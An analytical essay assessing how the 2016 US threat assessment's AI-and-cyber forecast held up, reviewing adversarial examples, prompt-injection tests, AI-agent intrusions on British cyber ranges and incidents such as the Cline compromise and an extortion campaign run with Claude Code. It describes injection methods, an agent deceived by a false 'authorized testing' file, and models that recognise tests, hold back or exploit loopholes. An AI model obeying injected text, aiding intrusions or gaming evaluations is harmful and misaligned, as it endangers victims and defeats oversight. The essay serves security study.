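# The AI passage in the 2016 US Worldwide Threat Assessment, and how its cyber forecast turned out

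## What the 2016 assessment said about AI, and how later assessments changed it

The Worldwide Threat Assessment, now called the Annual Threat Assessment, is the annual unclassified statement in which the US Director of National Intelligence tells Congress what dangers the country faces. The Director delivers it, but the judgements are those of the US intelligence agencies as a group, known as the Intelligence Community. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director who presented the 2026 edition, told a House committee that the briefing was a statutory duty and that it contained the agencies' assessments rather than her own opinions (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

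On 9 February 2016, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, presented that year's assessment to the Senate Armed Services Committee and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Its opening chapter, on cyber and technology, included two paragraphs on artificial intelligence. Among the implications of wider AI use, the agencies listed "increased vulnerability to cyberattack" and "difficulty in ascertaining attribution", that is, in establishing who carried out or ordered an attack. Ten years of tests and incidents now make it possible to check both judgements, though the result depends heavily on what the agencies meant by them.

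### The passage, clause by clause

*Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2016) first divides AI into two kinds. "Narrow AI" systems carry out specialized tasks, such as speech recognition. "General AI" systems would replicate many aspects of human cognition and were "perhaps still decades away". The two paragraphs on AI contain no other estimate of timing, and the cyber forecast does not depend on this one. The agencies tied their list of implications to "broader AI deployment", which in 2016 could only mean more use of narrow AI.

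The list has five items, all in one sentence: vulnerability to cyberattack, difficulty of attribution, help for foreign weapon and intelligence systems, the risk of accidents and resulting liability disputes, and unemployment. The agencies gave no reasons for them here. They ended the paragraph by noting that the United States led AI research globally and that research by foreign states was growing.

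The second paragraph gives reasons, but only for the first item. The agencies wrote that reliance on AI for autonomous decisions "is creating new vulnerabilities to cyberattacks and influence operations" (covert attempts to sway what people believe or decide). They cited the stock market as proof that this had already happened. They also listed benefits, including efficiency in civilian industry and national security, and possible gains to cybersecurity from automated network defense, which is software that detects and blocks intruders without waiting for a person.

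The paragraph ends with the vulnerabilities of AI systems, which people can disrupt or deceive in ways that "might be difficult to anticipate or quickly understand". Anyone who misleads or compromises an automated system might also gain further openings to damage other targets, specifically critical infrastructure or national security networks.

The next page has one more sentence on AI, under the heading "Integrity", which here means the accuracy and reliability of data. Clapper's agencies expected future cyber operations to focus more on altering data to affect decisions, reduce trust in systems or cause physical harm. They wrote that wider adoption of AI and of the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection) in places such as public utilities and health care "will only exacerbate these potential effects". They did not explain how. They probably reasoned that an automated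 system could adjust a pump in response to an absurd pressure reading that a technician might question.

### How sure were the agencies, and by when?

Intelligence analysts normally attach a word of probability to a forecast, and this chapter often does so. It forecasts that the consequences of innovation in information technology "will probably" be greater than ever and that the shift toward manipulating data will "almost certainly" come. In the AI paragraphs, "perhaps" qualifies the arrival of general AI, "potential" qualifies the gains from automated defense, and "might" qualifies both the difficulty of understanding deceptive tactics and the openings to damage infrastructure. The judgements on vulnerability and attribution have no such word, so readers can't tell whether the agencies thought them nearly certain or merely plausible. Those judgements can be scored on whether they pointed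 in the right direction, but not on how confident the agencies were.

The forecast also has no date. The chapter begins by mentioning "the next few years", but that phrase refers to information technology in general. Without a deadline, the forecast can never quite be proved wrong, since its defenders can always ask for more time. Ten years seems a fair allowance, because the agencies put the judgement partly in the present tense.

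### AI as target or AI as attacker's tool

The agencies' phrase "increased vulnerability to cyberattack" is loose enough to cover two different threats. An AI system may be the target of an attack that deceives, corrupts or takes it over. AI may also be a tool that people use to do some or all of the work of attacking any system, including one that contains no AI.

Almost everything that Clapper's agencies went on to explain concerns AI as a target. The new vulnerabilities in the second paragraph come from relying on AI for decisions. The deceptive tactics are aimed at AI systems, and the sentence on utilities and hospitals is about feeding bad data to machines that will act on it. The agencies did not write anywhere in the AI paragraphs, or in the sentence under "Integrity", that an attacker might use AI to find a software flaw, write malicious code or run an intrusion. They came closest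 when they mentioned automated network defense, which uses AI for cyber work, but on the defender's side. They did not mention AI in the chapter's paragraphs on Russia, China, Iran, North Korea or criminals.

There is still a case for the wider reading. The list of five covers AI deployment by anyone, and its third item is plainly about foreign states using AI for their own ends. The item on attribution also fits the wider reading better. If attackers use AI to write their code and messages, investigators may no longer be able to recognize a group by its habits of style and language. It is harder to see why the victim's use of AI would hide the culprit, though one possible reason is that a deceived system can look like a broken one, so investigators must first work out whether there was an attack. The agencies gave neither explanation. When they discussed attribution itself two pages later,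 they blamed better tradecraft, proxies and cover organizations, and did not mention AI.

The forecast's score depends on which meaning is used. If only AI as target counts, the agencies get credit for predicting attacks against AI systems but not for intrusions that hackers carried out with AI against ordinary networks. Accepting both meanings makes the forecast very hard to get wrong, because nearly any cyber incident that involves AI can count as a success. It is fairest to score the two meanings separately, bearing in mind that the agencies argued for AI as target and that their wording at most allows AI as attacker's tool.

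### What would count for or against each judgement

An attack would support the judgement about AI as a target if the attacker misled or took over an AI system and so reached data, money or machinery that ordinary software would have protected. Laboratory tests can show that AI systems are open to such attacks, but only real incidents can show that the weakness matters in use. The evidence would count against the judgement if organizations had adopted AI widely and attackers had tried to exploit it, but the harm had rarely gone further than a chatbot producing something embarrassing.

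Judging whether attackers' use of AI has made networks more vulnerable requires knowing what AI added to the attacks. The clearest cases would involve an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. If an agent breaks into a network that its operator lacked the skill to enter, or does so faster or more cheaply than any human team could, AI has made that network more vulnerable. A criminal's use of a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email that would have worked anyway is much weaker evidence.

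Two complications apply to both. First, the agencies were describing an effect of AI deployment, so "increased" means higher than in a world with less AI, not higher than in 2016. A rise in cyberattacks since 2016 therefore proves little by itself; ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, was already spreading when Clapper testified. Second, the agencies expected gains from automated defense but did not say whether their judgement about vulnerability already accounted for them. If AI helps defenders find and repair flaws faster than it helps attackers exploit them, the judgement holds only if it excludes those gains.

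The attribution judgement needs stronger evidence than an unsolved case, because many cases went unsolved long before AI was useful to hackers. An investigation would support the judgement if the hackers' use of AI delayed the attribution, lowered investigators' confidence in it or led them to blame the wrong party. Quick, confident attributions of attacks that relied heavily on AI would count against it, as would evidence that AI helps investigators at least as much as it helps hackers.

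### The stock-market precedent

The agencies' only evidence was that false data and unexpected behavior by algorithms had already "caused significant fluctuations in the stock market", because traders relied on automated systems. They named no event, but two episodes fit the description well, one involving false data and the other involving unexpected behavior by algorithms.

The mention of false data may refer to a tweet from April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped sharply and recovered within minutes. The mention of algorithm behavior may refer to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely rebounded the same afternoon, while automated trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. Neither identification is certain, but both events were well known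 by 2016.

The tweet and the flash crash support less than the agencies concluded from them. Neither involved an attacker using AI. The hackers behind the tweet broke into a social media account, not a trading system. Programs that scanned the news for alarming words then reacted to the false report roughly as their designers intended. This is a good early example of AI as a target, since it shows that an attacker can influence an automated system by controlling its input. But human traders saw the same tweet, so it is hard to say how much of the market's fall the programs caused. The flash crash is better evidence that automated systems can interact in ways nobody planned, which is closer to the agencies' separate item on accidents than to cyberattack. Many trading programs of that period followed fixed rules, so it is also questionable whether they count as AI.

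The example is an odd choice given the previous year's assessment. Clapper (2015), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, had also forecast more attacks on the integrity of data, but used the financial sector as an example of resistance to them. To manipulate data there, an attacker would have to get past institutional checks such as market monitoring and clearing (in which a central body verifies and settles trades). A year later the agencies cited the same sector to show how automated decisions go wrong. The two positions are compatible, since the markets recovered quickly on both occasions. Together they suggest that deceiving an automated system does lasting damage mainly where no other safeguard catches the error, a condition the 2016 passage omits.

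### Was the 2016 passage new?

The AI passage was new compared with the previous two assessments. The 2015 statement does not mention AI in any chapter. The chapters on global threats in Clapper (2014), *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, do not mention it either, although they include a passage on emerging technology that covers the Internet of Things, networked health care, virtual currencies and three-dimensional printing. The legal and security site Lawfare singled out the Internet of Things as the notable technology in the 2014 assessment.

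In 2016, GTS Coalition's *Sorting out the ODNI's World Threat Assessment*, a trade group's summary, listed the Internet of Things and the deployment of AI as new concerns in the cyber chapter. The passage would be the first US intelligence warning about AI only if no such warning appeared in the assessments of 2009 to 2013 or in the long-range forecasts that the National Intelligence Council, the agencies' center for long-term analysis, published in 2008 and 2012.

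### The hearing and the reception

Clapper gave AI one sentence in his spoken testimony. He told senators that AI would let computers make autonomous decisions about data and physical systems and could disrupt labor markets, according to the hearing record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2017). Just before that, he had said that innovation would bring new security vulnerabilities, but he connected them to the Internet of Things and its tens of billions of devices rather than to AI. Of the five implications in the written assessment, he mentioned only unemployment, and he said nothing about AI and attribution.

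Neither of the committee's leaders mentioned AI in an opening statement. The chairman, Richard Burr, said that cyber and technology headed the list of global threats, although the assessment says that the order of its topics does not necessarily reflect their importance. He then discussed the Islamic State's use of the internet. The vice chairman, Dianne Feinstein, asked for the witnesses' views on encryption.

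Some of the press coverage also put insecure smart devices at the top, including Allen's *US Select Committee Calls Internet of Things a "Threat" to National Security*, a story for the technology site eTeknix. This was a reasonable guide to what seemed urgent that February, because such devices were already in people's homes and the agencies had placed them ahead of AI in the chapter.

### The wording in 2026

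By 2026 AI had grown from two paragraphs into a theme of the whole assessment. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, describes a document in three parts, on the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors". The technological part covers AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the agencies discussed AI in combat and in economic competition but did not mention disinformation. In 2016 they had named both cyberattacks and influence operations as results of relying on AI.

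ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) states in its AI section that AI could influence both offensive and defensive cyber operations. On cyber operations, the 2016 passage had mentioned only automated defense. The cautious 2026 wording leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The Director went further in person than that sentence did. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told the Senate committee on 18 March that AI will likely accelerate cyber threats, and she cited an extortion case from August 2025 as an example. The 2016 judgement had no word of probability like her "likely". Her claim is also narrower, because accelerating a threat means making existing kinds of attack come faster, which investigators can look for in the record, whereas "increased vulnerability" could mean almost anything.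 It is unclear why her wording was firmer than that of the AI section, which came out the same day. The reason may be that an oral statement has to make a few points briefly, and caveats tend to be cut first.

Three months later, on 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a much more urgent joint warning about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes its central warning that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) summarises the message as saying that AI would soon boost offensive hacking and that urgent action was needed.

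The agencies' sentence is about how long a defender can trust a risk assessment before it goes out of date, but the headlines changed its meaning. Euronews' *AI cyber threat 'months, not years' away, intelligence agencies warn* (2026) presented "months" as the time until the threat arrives, as did Computer Weekly's title. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* made it a deadline for AI to defeat existing defenses. The agencies' claim is more modest, though awkward for any assessment that appears only once a year, as the US Intelligence Community's does. As a forecast of the threat's arrival, "months" would also have been late, because Gabbard had cited a case from the previous summer.

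By December officials had moved from forecasting events to reporting them. On 5 December 2026 the FBI announced that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including government and law enforcement. It did not say who was responsible. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau wrote "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a Trump administration executive order requires the term. The new term is not evidence about the technology, so it does not correct the 2016 statement that general AI was decades away. The FBI was describing AI as a tool for attackers, the meaning that Clapper's agencies had left unstated.

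## Controlled tests of AI systems as targets and as attackers

### Misleading a classifier

Clapper's agencies wrote most about how AI systems could be deceived, a weakness that researchers had already demonstrated. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which dealt partly with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give a wrong answer, and found changes too faint for a person to notice. The same altered picture often fooled a second classifier trained on different data, so an attacker may not need access to the target system.

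A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, and a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 of them. In the simplest case, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone shifts every number by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The total then rises by ε × n × m, where n is how many numbers there are and m is the average size of the weights. Because n is so large, the total can rise a lot even though no pixel changes visibly.

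Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the three researchers argued that they behave enough like one to share the weakness. In their best-known example, a network was 57.7% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After the alteration, it was 99.3% confident that the photograph showed a gibbon. As a defense, they also tried training a network on both normal and altered pictures. On handwritten digits, its error rate on altered pictures fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the improvement applied only to the kind of alteration used in the training.

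The agencies cited no research, so it is unclear whether they knew of this work. Either way, research had already established that people could deceive AI systems, so the agencies deserve credit mainly for expecting the problem to matter once organizations relied on those systems.

### Prompt injection

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, introduced a weakness that attackers can exploit without mathematics. A model receives its user's request and whatever it has to read, such as an email or a web page, as one stream of text. Developers train it to follow the request and treat everything else as information, but training only makes this likely. Someone who controls a web page can therefore write instructions into it that the model may follow, an attack called prompt injection.

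Suppose a baker adds a line to the shop's website asking any AI that reads the page to reply in rhyme. The text is white on a white background, so human visitors don't see it. A customer who asks an assistant for the opening hours gets them in verse. This is harmless because the assistant can only write, but an agent that can also send email or make payments could do real damage by obeying a similar line.

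Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, measured the risk in August 2025, when it began a trial of an agent that operates the Chrome web browser. It used 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one scenario, an email told the agent to delete the user's messages, supposedly for security reasons. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. That November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with further safeguards. Even at that rate, an attacker who sends the same email to ten thousand people could succeed many times, and Anthropic acknowledged that the risk was still meaningful.

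Figures like these depend on how hard the testers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules). They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The 1% figure is better evidence than the 11.2% because Anthropic obtained it with an attacking program that adapted its attempts, though the company built both the attack and the defense.

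The laboratory evidence favors the 2016 judgement about AI systems as targets. Developers have made prompt injection much less likely to work but have not found a way to rule it out. Limiting what an agent may do without asking its user is probably the safer protection, because it still helps when an injection succeeds.

### The contest of August 2016

The first big public test of automated hacking came six months after Clapper's hearing. On 4 August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and show that it could exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. A system lost points if its repairs slowed a program down or broke it.

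The company ForAllSecure won the contest and $2 million with a program called Mayhem. Mayhem relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution, neither of which depends much on machine learning. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for the value that would lead the program to a particular line of code. The contest programs ran on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had created for the contest, so the task was far simpler than attacking a real company. Mayhem then competed against human teams at the hacker convention DEF CON and finished last.

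DARPA had announced the contest in 2013, so people in the US government already knew of the idea that machines might find and exploit flaws by themselves when the Intelligence Community left it out of the AI paragraphs. The omission was defensible in 2016, given how poorly Mayhem did against people.

### The British network tests of 2026

Ten years after the assessment, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was publishing tests of whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack on a company takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to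 finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

This was an easy target because the network was weakly defended, the model already had access to it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. AISI reported that a newer version of the model solved the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

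The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports how three OpenAI models performed on it. The network has separate account-management systems for the corporate, management and research divisions, so breaking into one does not automatically open the others. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in.

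The models had to obtain a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research division, and they received no advice on how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be high for an unaided attack on a hardened network.

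| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the median cost of $168 is less than a professional security tester would normally charge for a day. The institute was more struck by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the staff had expected the range to hold for much longer.

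Both the networks and the models differ between April and December, so it is risky to read the change as a growth rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are a more useful comparison, since it faced the same network as its successors. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, also found a large but less dramatic gap on a broader set of challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60% of them, so its perfect record on Zero Energy does not show that it can break into any system.

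### How far the results carry over to real networks

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than its designers intended or than a well-run company would be. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as internal, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This weakens the result as evidence about whether models can break into a network, but much less as evidence about what they can do once inside. Real intruders also often avoid that first step by using a stolen password.

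The network also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, which may be the most important gap. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given alert defenders time to notice the attacker and cut it off. Zorz adds that the institute had switched off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked the latest security updates. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, so the test measured what the models can do and gives little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do.

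Other differences probably made the test harder than real life. Zero Energy was small and tidy, without the old machines and forgotten accounts that build up in most organizations. It had no employees for an attacker to trick. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that in the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The institute expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on its results.

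More generally, models may not behave in tests as they would elsewhere. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review for which more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that recognizes a test may hold back, so that testers miss a dangerous ability, while one that finds a loophole may look more capable than it is. The router error in Zero Energy was such a loophole, although real networks also have misconfigured routers. Holding back can hardly explain the Astra models' success, but because it is possible, another model's failure would not prove that model safe.

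Tests on cyber ranges can show that a model can carry out an attack under stated conditions, but not how often such attacks will happen or how many will get past a working security team. The British results support the 2016 judgement, if it is read as being about AI as an attacker's tool, more strongly than any evidence available even a year earlier. A network that would have withstood GPT-5.6 Sol fell to its successors at a price almost any criminal could pay.

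### Senator Warner's remark

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, made a more alarming claim about real networks at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026. He said that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. According to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, and the quotation spread on social media without that context.

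The event was an authorized exercise. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* cites an unnamed US official, who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the tests together, using the company's Mythos model. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that it had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Warner's "broke into" describes exploiting vulnerabilities, not just finding them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

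The official's version is safer to rely on, because it is specific and Warner was relaying what someone else had told him. Even in that version, a model quickly found weaknesses in some of the most carefully protected computers in the United States. But there are no public details of what access the model started with or how much help people gave it, so the exercise adds little to the evidence from the British tests.

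### Automated defense

The 2016 passage also mentioned "potential gains" from automated network defense. The best results so far have come from the related work of finding and repairing flaws before anyone attacks. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing. The systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws, whereas DARPA's 2016 contest had needed a toy operating system. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not known about and supplied repairs for 11 of them. The average cost per task was about $152, close to what it cost for GPT-6.2 Astra to break into Zero Energy.

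Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a specific kind, which repairing flaws one at a time cannot do. It produces a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the program behaves correctly on every permitted input. This used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components for building larger programs. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem, and Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

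The proofs show that the tested code will finish without crashing or misusing memory, and memory errors are a common way into a computer. The proofs cover less than "123 secure libraries" would suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 particular routes into the code, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Proofs about a library also can't protect against a stolen password or a badly configured router.

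Stopping an intruder who is already inside, which is closer to what Clapper's agencies had in mind, has proved harder to delegate to AI. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gave two reasons in a September 2026 blog post that Martin summarizes. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an attack has worked, whereas a defender often can't tell whether an action helped. And a defensive mistake, such as a firewall rule that blocks an essential service, can do the same damage as the attack. A person therefore has to approve each step, so the defender loses much of AI's speed. Chismon concluded that organizations could not yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

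AI's gains in repairing software flaws have moved beyond the laboratory. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that AI is helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the kernel at the core of Linux had patched more than a thousand in a month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, though Horne expected one. Repairs protect only those who install them, and a published repair can also show an attacker where the flaw was. AI may therefore widen the gap between organizations that update quickly and those that don't.

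## Reported attacks involving AI, 2016 to 2026

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, six weeks after Clapper's hearing, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from the conversations. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent game developer. Some users had discovered that it would repeat any sentence on request, and others steered it with leading questions. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day and later blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the program.

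Tay's posts were public, so the facts are not in doubt. Microsoft had failed to anticipate how people would mislead the chatbot, which is close to what the agencies had warned about. But nobody stole data or money, and the damage was mostly to Microsoft's reputation. The risk grew when companies began giving AI systems passwords and permission to run code.

### AI assistants as the way in

The clearest case so far involves Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant. In December 2025 it set up an AI model to sort the bug reports that anyone can submit to its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Someone put instructions in the title of a report, and the model followed them. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse, the attacker combined this prompt injection with a weakness in Cline's automated workflow to get the credentials for publishing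 new versions of the assistant. On 17 February 2026 the attacker released a version that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, without asking the user.

The security company StepSecurity estimated that developers downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours (cited in The Hacker News, 2026). Cline stated that no malicious code had reached anyone and that it had found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an analysis of the incident, dates the theft of the credentials to 27 January, three weeks before anyone used them, and concludes that the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration rather than a malicious campaign. A criminal with the same access could have sent malware to thousands of programmers.

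The AI model did create a vulnerability, because a simple program that sorted reports by keyword would not have followed an instruction in a title. But ordinary software can have a similar vulnerability. In August 2025 hackers broke into Nx, a popular set of tools for programmers, by hiding a command in the title of a proposed code change. A conventional script ran the command, and the hackers went on to release versions of Nx that searched users' computers for passwords and keys. If the malware found an AI coding assistant installed, it prompted the assistant to help with the search. The security company GitGuardian counted more than 2,000 stolen secrets. The malware also gathered secrets with conventional code, so it is hard to tell how much the assistants contributed.

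In a larger theft that month, hackers targeted Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. They stole the digital keys that connected Drift to those companies' other software, and Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations. The hackers didn't have to deceive the chat agent, and the keys to any other connected program would have worked as well. The case therefore supports only a weak form of the 2016 judgement, which is that companies connect AI systems to many others to make them useful, and each connection gives a thief something to steal.

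Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, describes hackers who steal access tokens for AI services so they can run models at someone else's expense.

There is less evidence that prompt injection has made money for criminals. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for the purpose. Both reports suggest that criminals consider the method worth trying, but finding hidden text on a website does not show that any agent sent cryptocurrency.

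Alibaba Cloud used prompt injection as a measure against abuse, as The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) explains. Its prompts asked AI agents for data from the user's machine and for the agents' own operating instructions. In December 2026 the company promised to stop sending them.

Researchers rather than attackers found many of the flaws that make the news. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Chrome agent and the stored memory that some agents consult in later sessions. Findings like these belong with the laboratory evidence, because developers may be able to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. They don't always fix it in time. Cline's attacker, for example, used a flaw that a researcher had already found.

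### Critical infrastructure and national security networks

There is no well-documented public case of the most serious outcome in the 2016 passage, in which someone damages critical infrastructure or a national security network by deceiving an AI system. Hackers have used AI to reach such targets, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but the agencies had warned about attackers who deceive the victim's own AI.

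The lack of reported cases is weak evidence against the warning. Utilities and armed forces have good reasons to keep such incidents secret. They may also have been slow to let AI control anything important. If so, the reliance on autonomous decisions that the agencies described has hardly begun there.

### The August 2025 extortion

As an example of AI in cyber operations, Gabbard told the Senate in March 2026 about a case in which the attacker used AI. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

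The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorized security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of the remote-access points that employees use to connect to company networks. It then helped the criminal collect passwords and move through the networks, and suggested new disguises for the malware when earlier ones failed to get past security software. It also sorted the stolen records and studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

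The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of using ransomware. In ransom notes that Claude Code wrote, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also wrote that some demands went above $500,000.

Anthropic can know much about what its agent did because the criminal used the company's own service, but it is less able to know what the victims lost. It named no victims and did not report whether any paid, and the instructions and ransom notes it published are simulations. News stories such as the one in The Japan Times (2025) relied on the company's account. Anthropic concluded that AI can give one person the impact of a criminal team. That seems plausible given the number of victims, but the company did not establish what this criminal could have done without Claude.

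Gabbard attributed the extortion only to "cyber actors" and named no state, but Defense One described her example as a "China-run" operation. Anthropic's report names no country either. Its only hint is a request to communicate in Russian in the simulated instruction file, which proves little about where the criminal lived or worked. The report separately covers a Chinese hacker who used Claude. Defense One may have confused the extortion with that case or with the espionage campaign of that November.

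### The two cases in the GAO report

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and policy for Congress, put two more recent incidents at the front of its November 2026 report, *AI and Cybersecurity*. Its summary of them cites only "industry reporting", but the descriptions closely match reports by Amazon and the British security company Sophos.

GAO wrote that in February 2026 a hacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into "several devices" with stolen passwords. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, evidently first reported the incident in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). According to AWS, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic between a company's network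 and the internet, and these had login pages that anyone online could reach. The attackers tried commonly reused passwords on accounts that required no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. They did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls.

Once inside, the attackers relied on AI for almost everything. One model wrote their tools and step-by-step plans. They turned to a second model when they got stuck, and in one case gave it a complete map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to get further into the network. At several organizations they copied the entire database of employees' login credentials. They also went after backups, as attackers often do before deploying ransomware, but Amazon did not report that they had deployed any.

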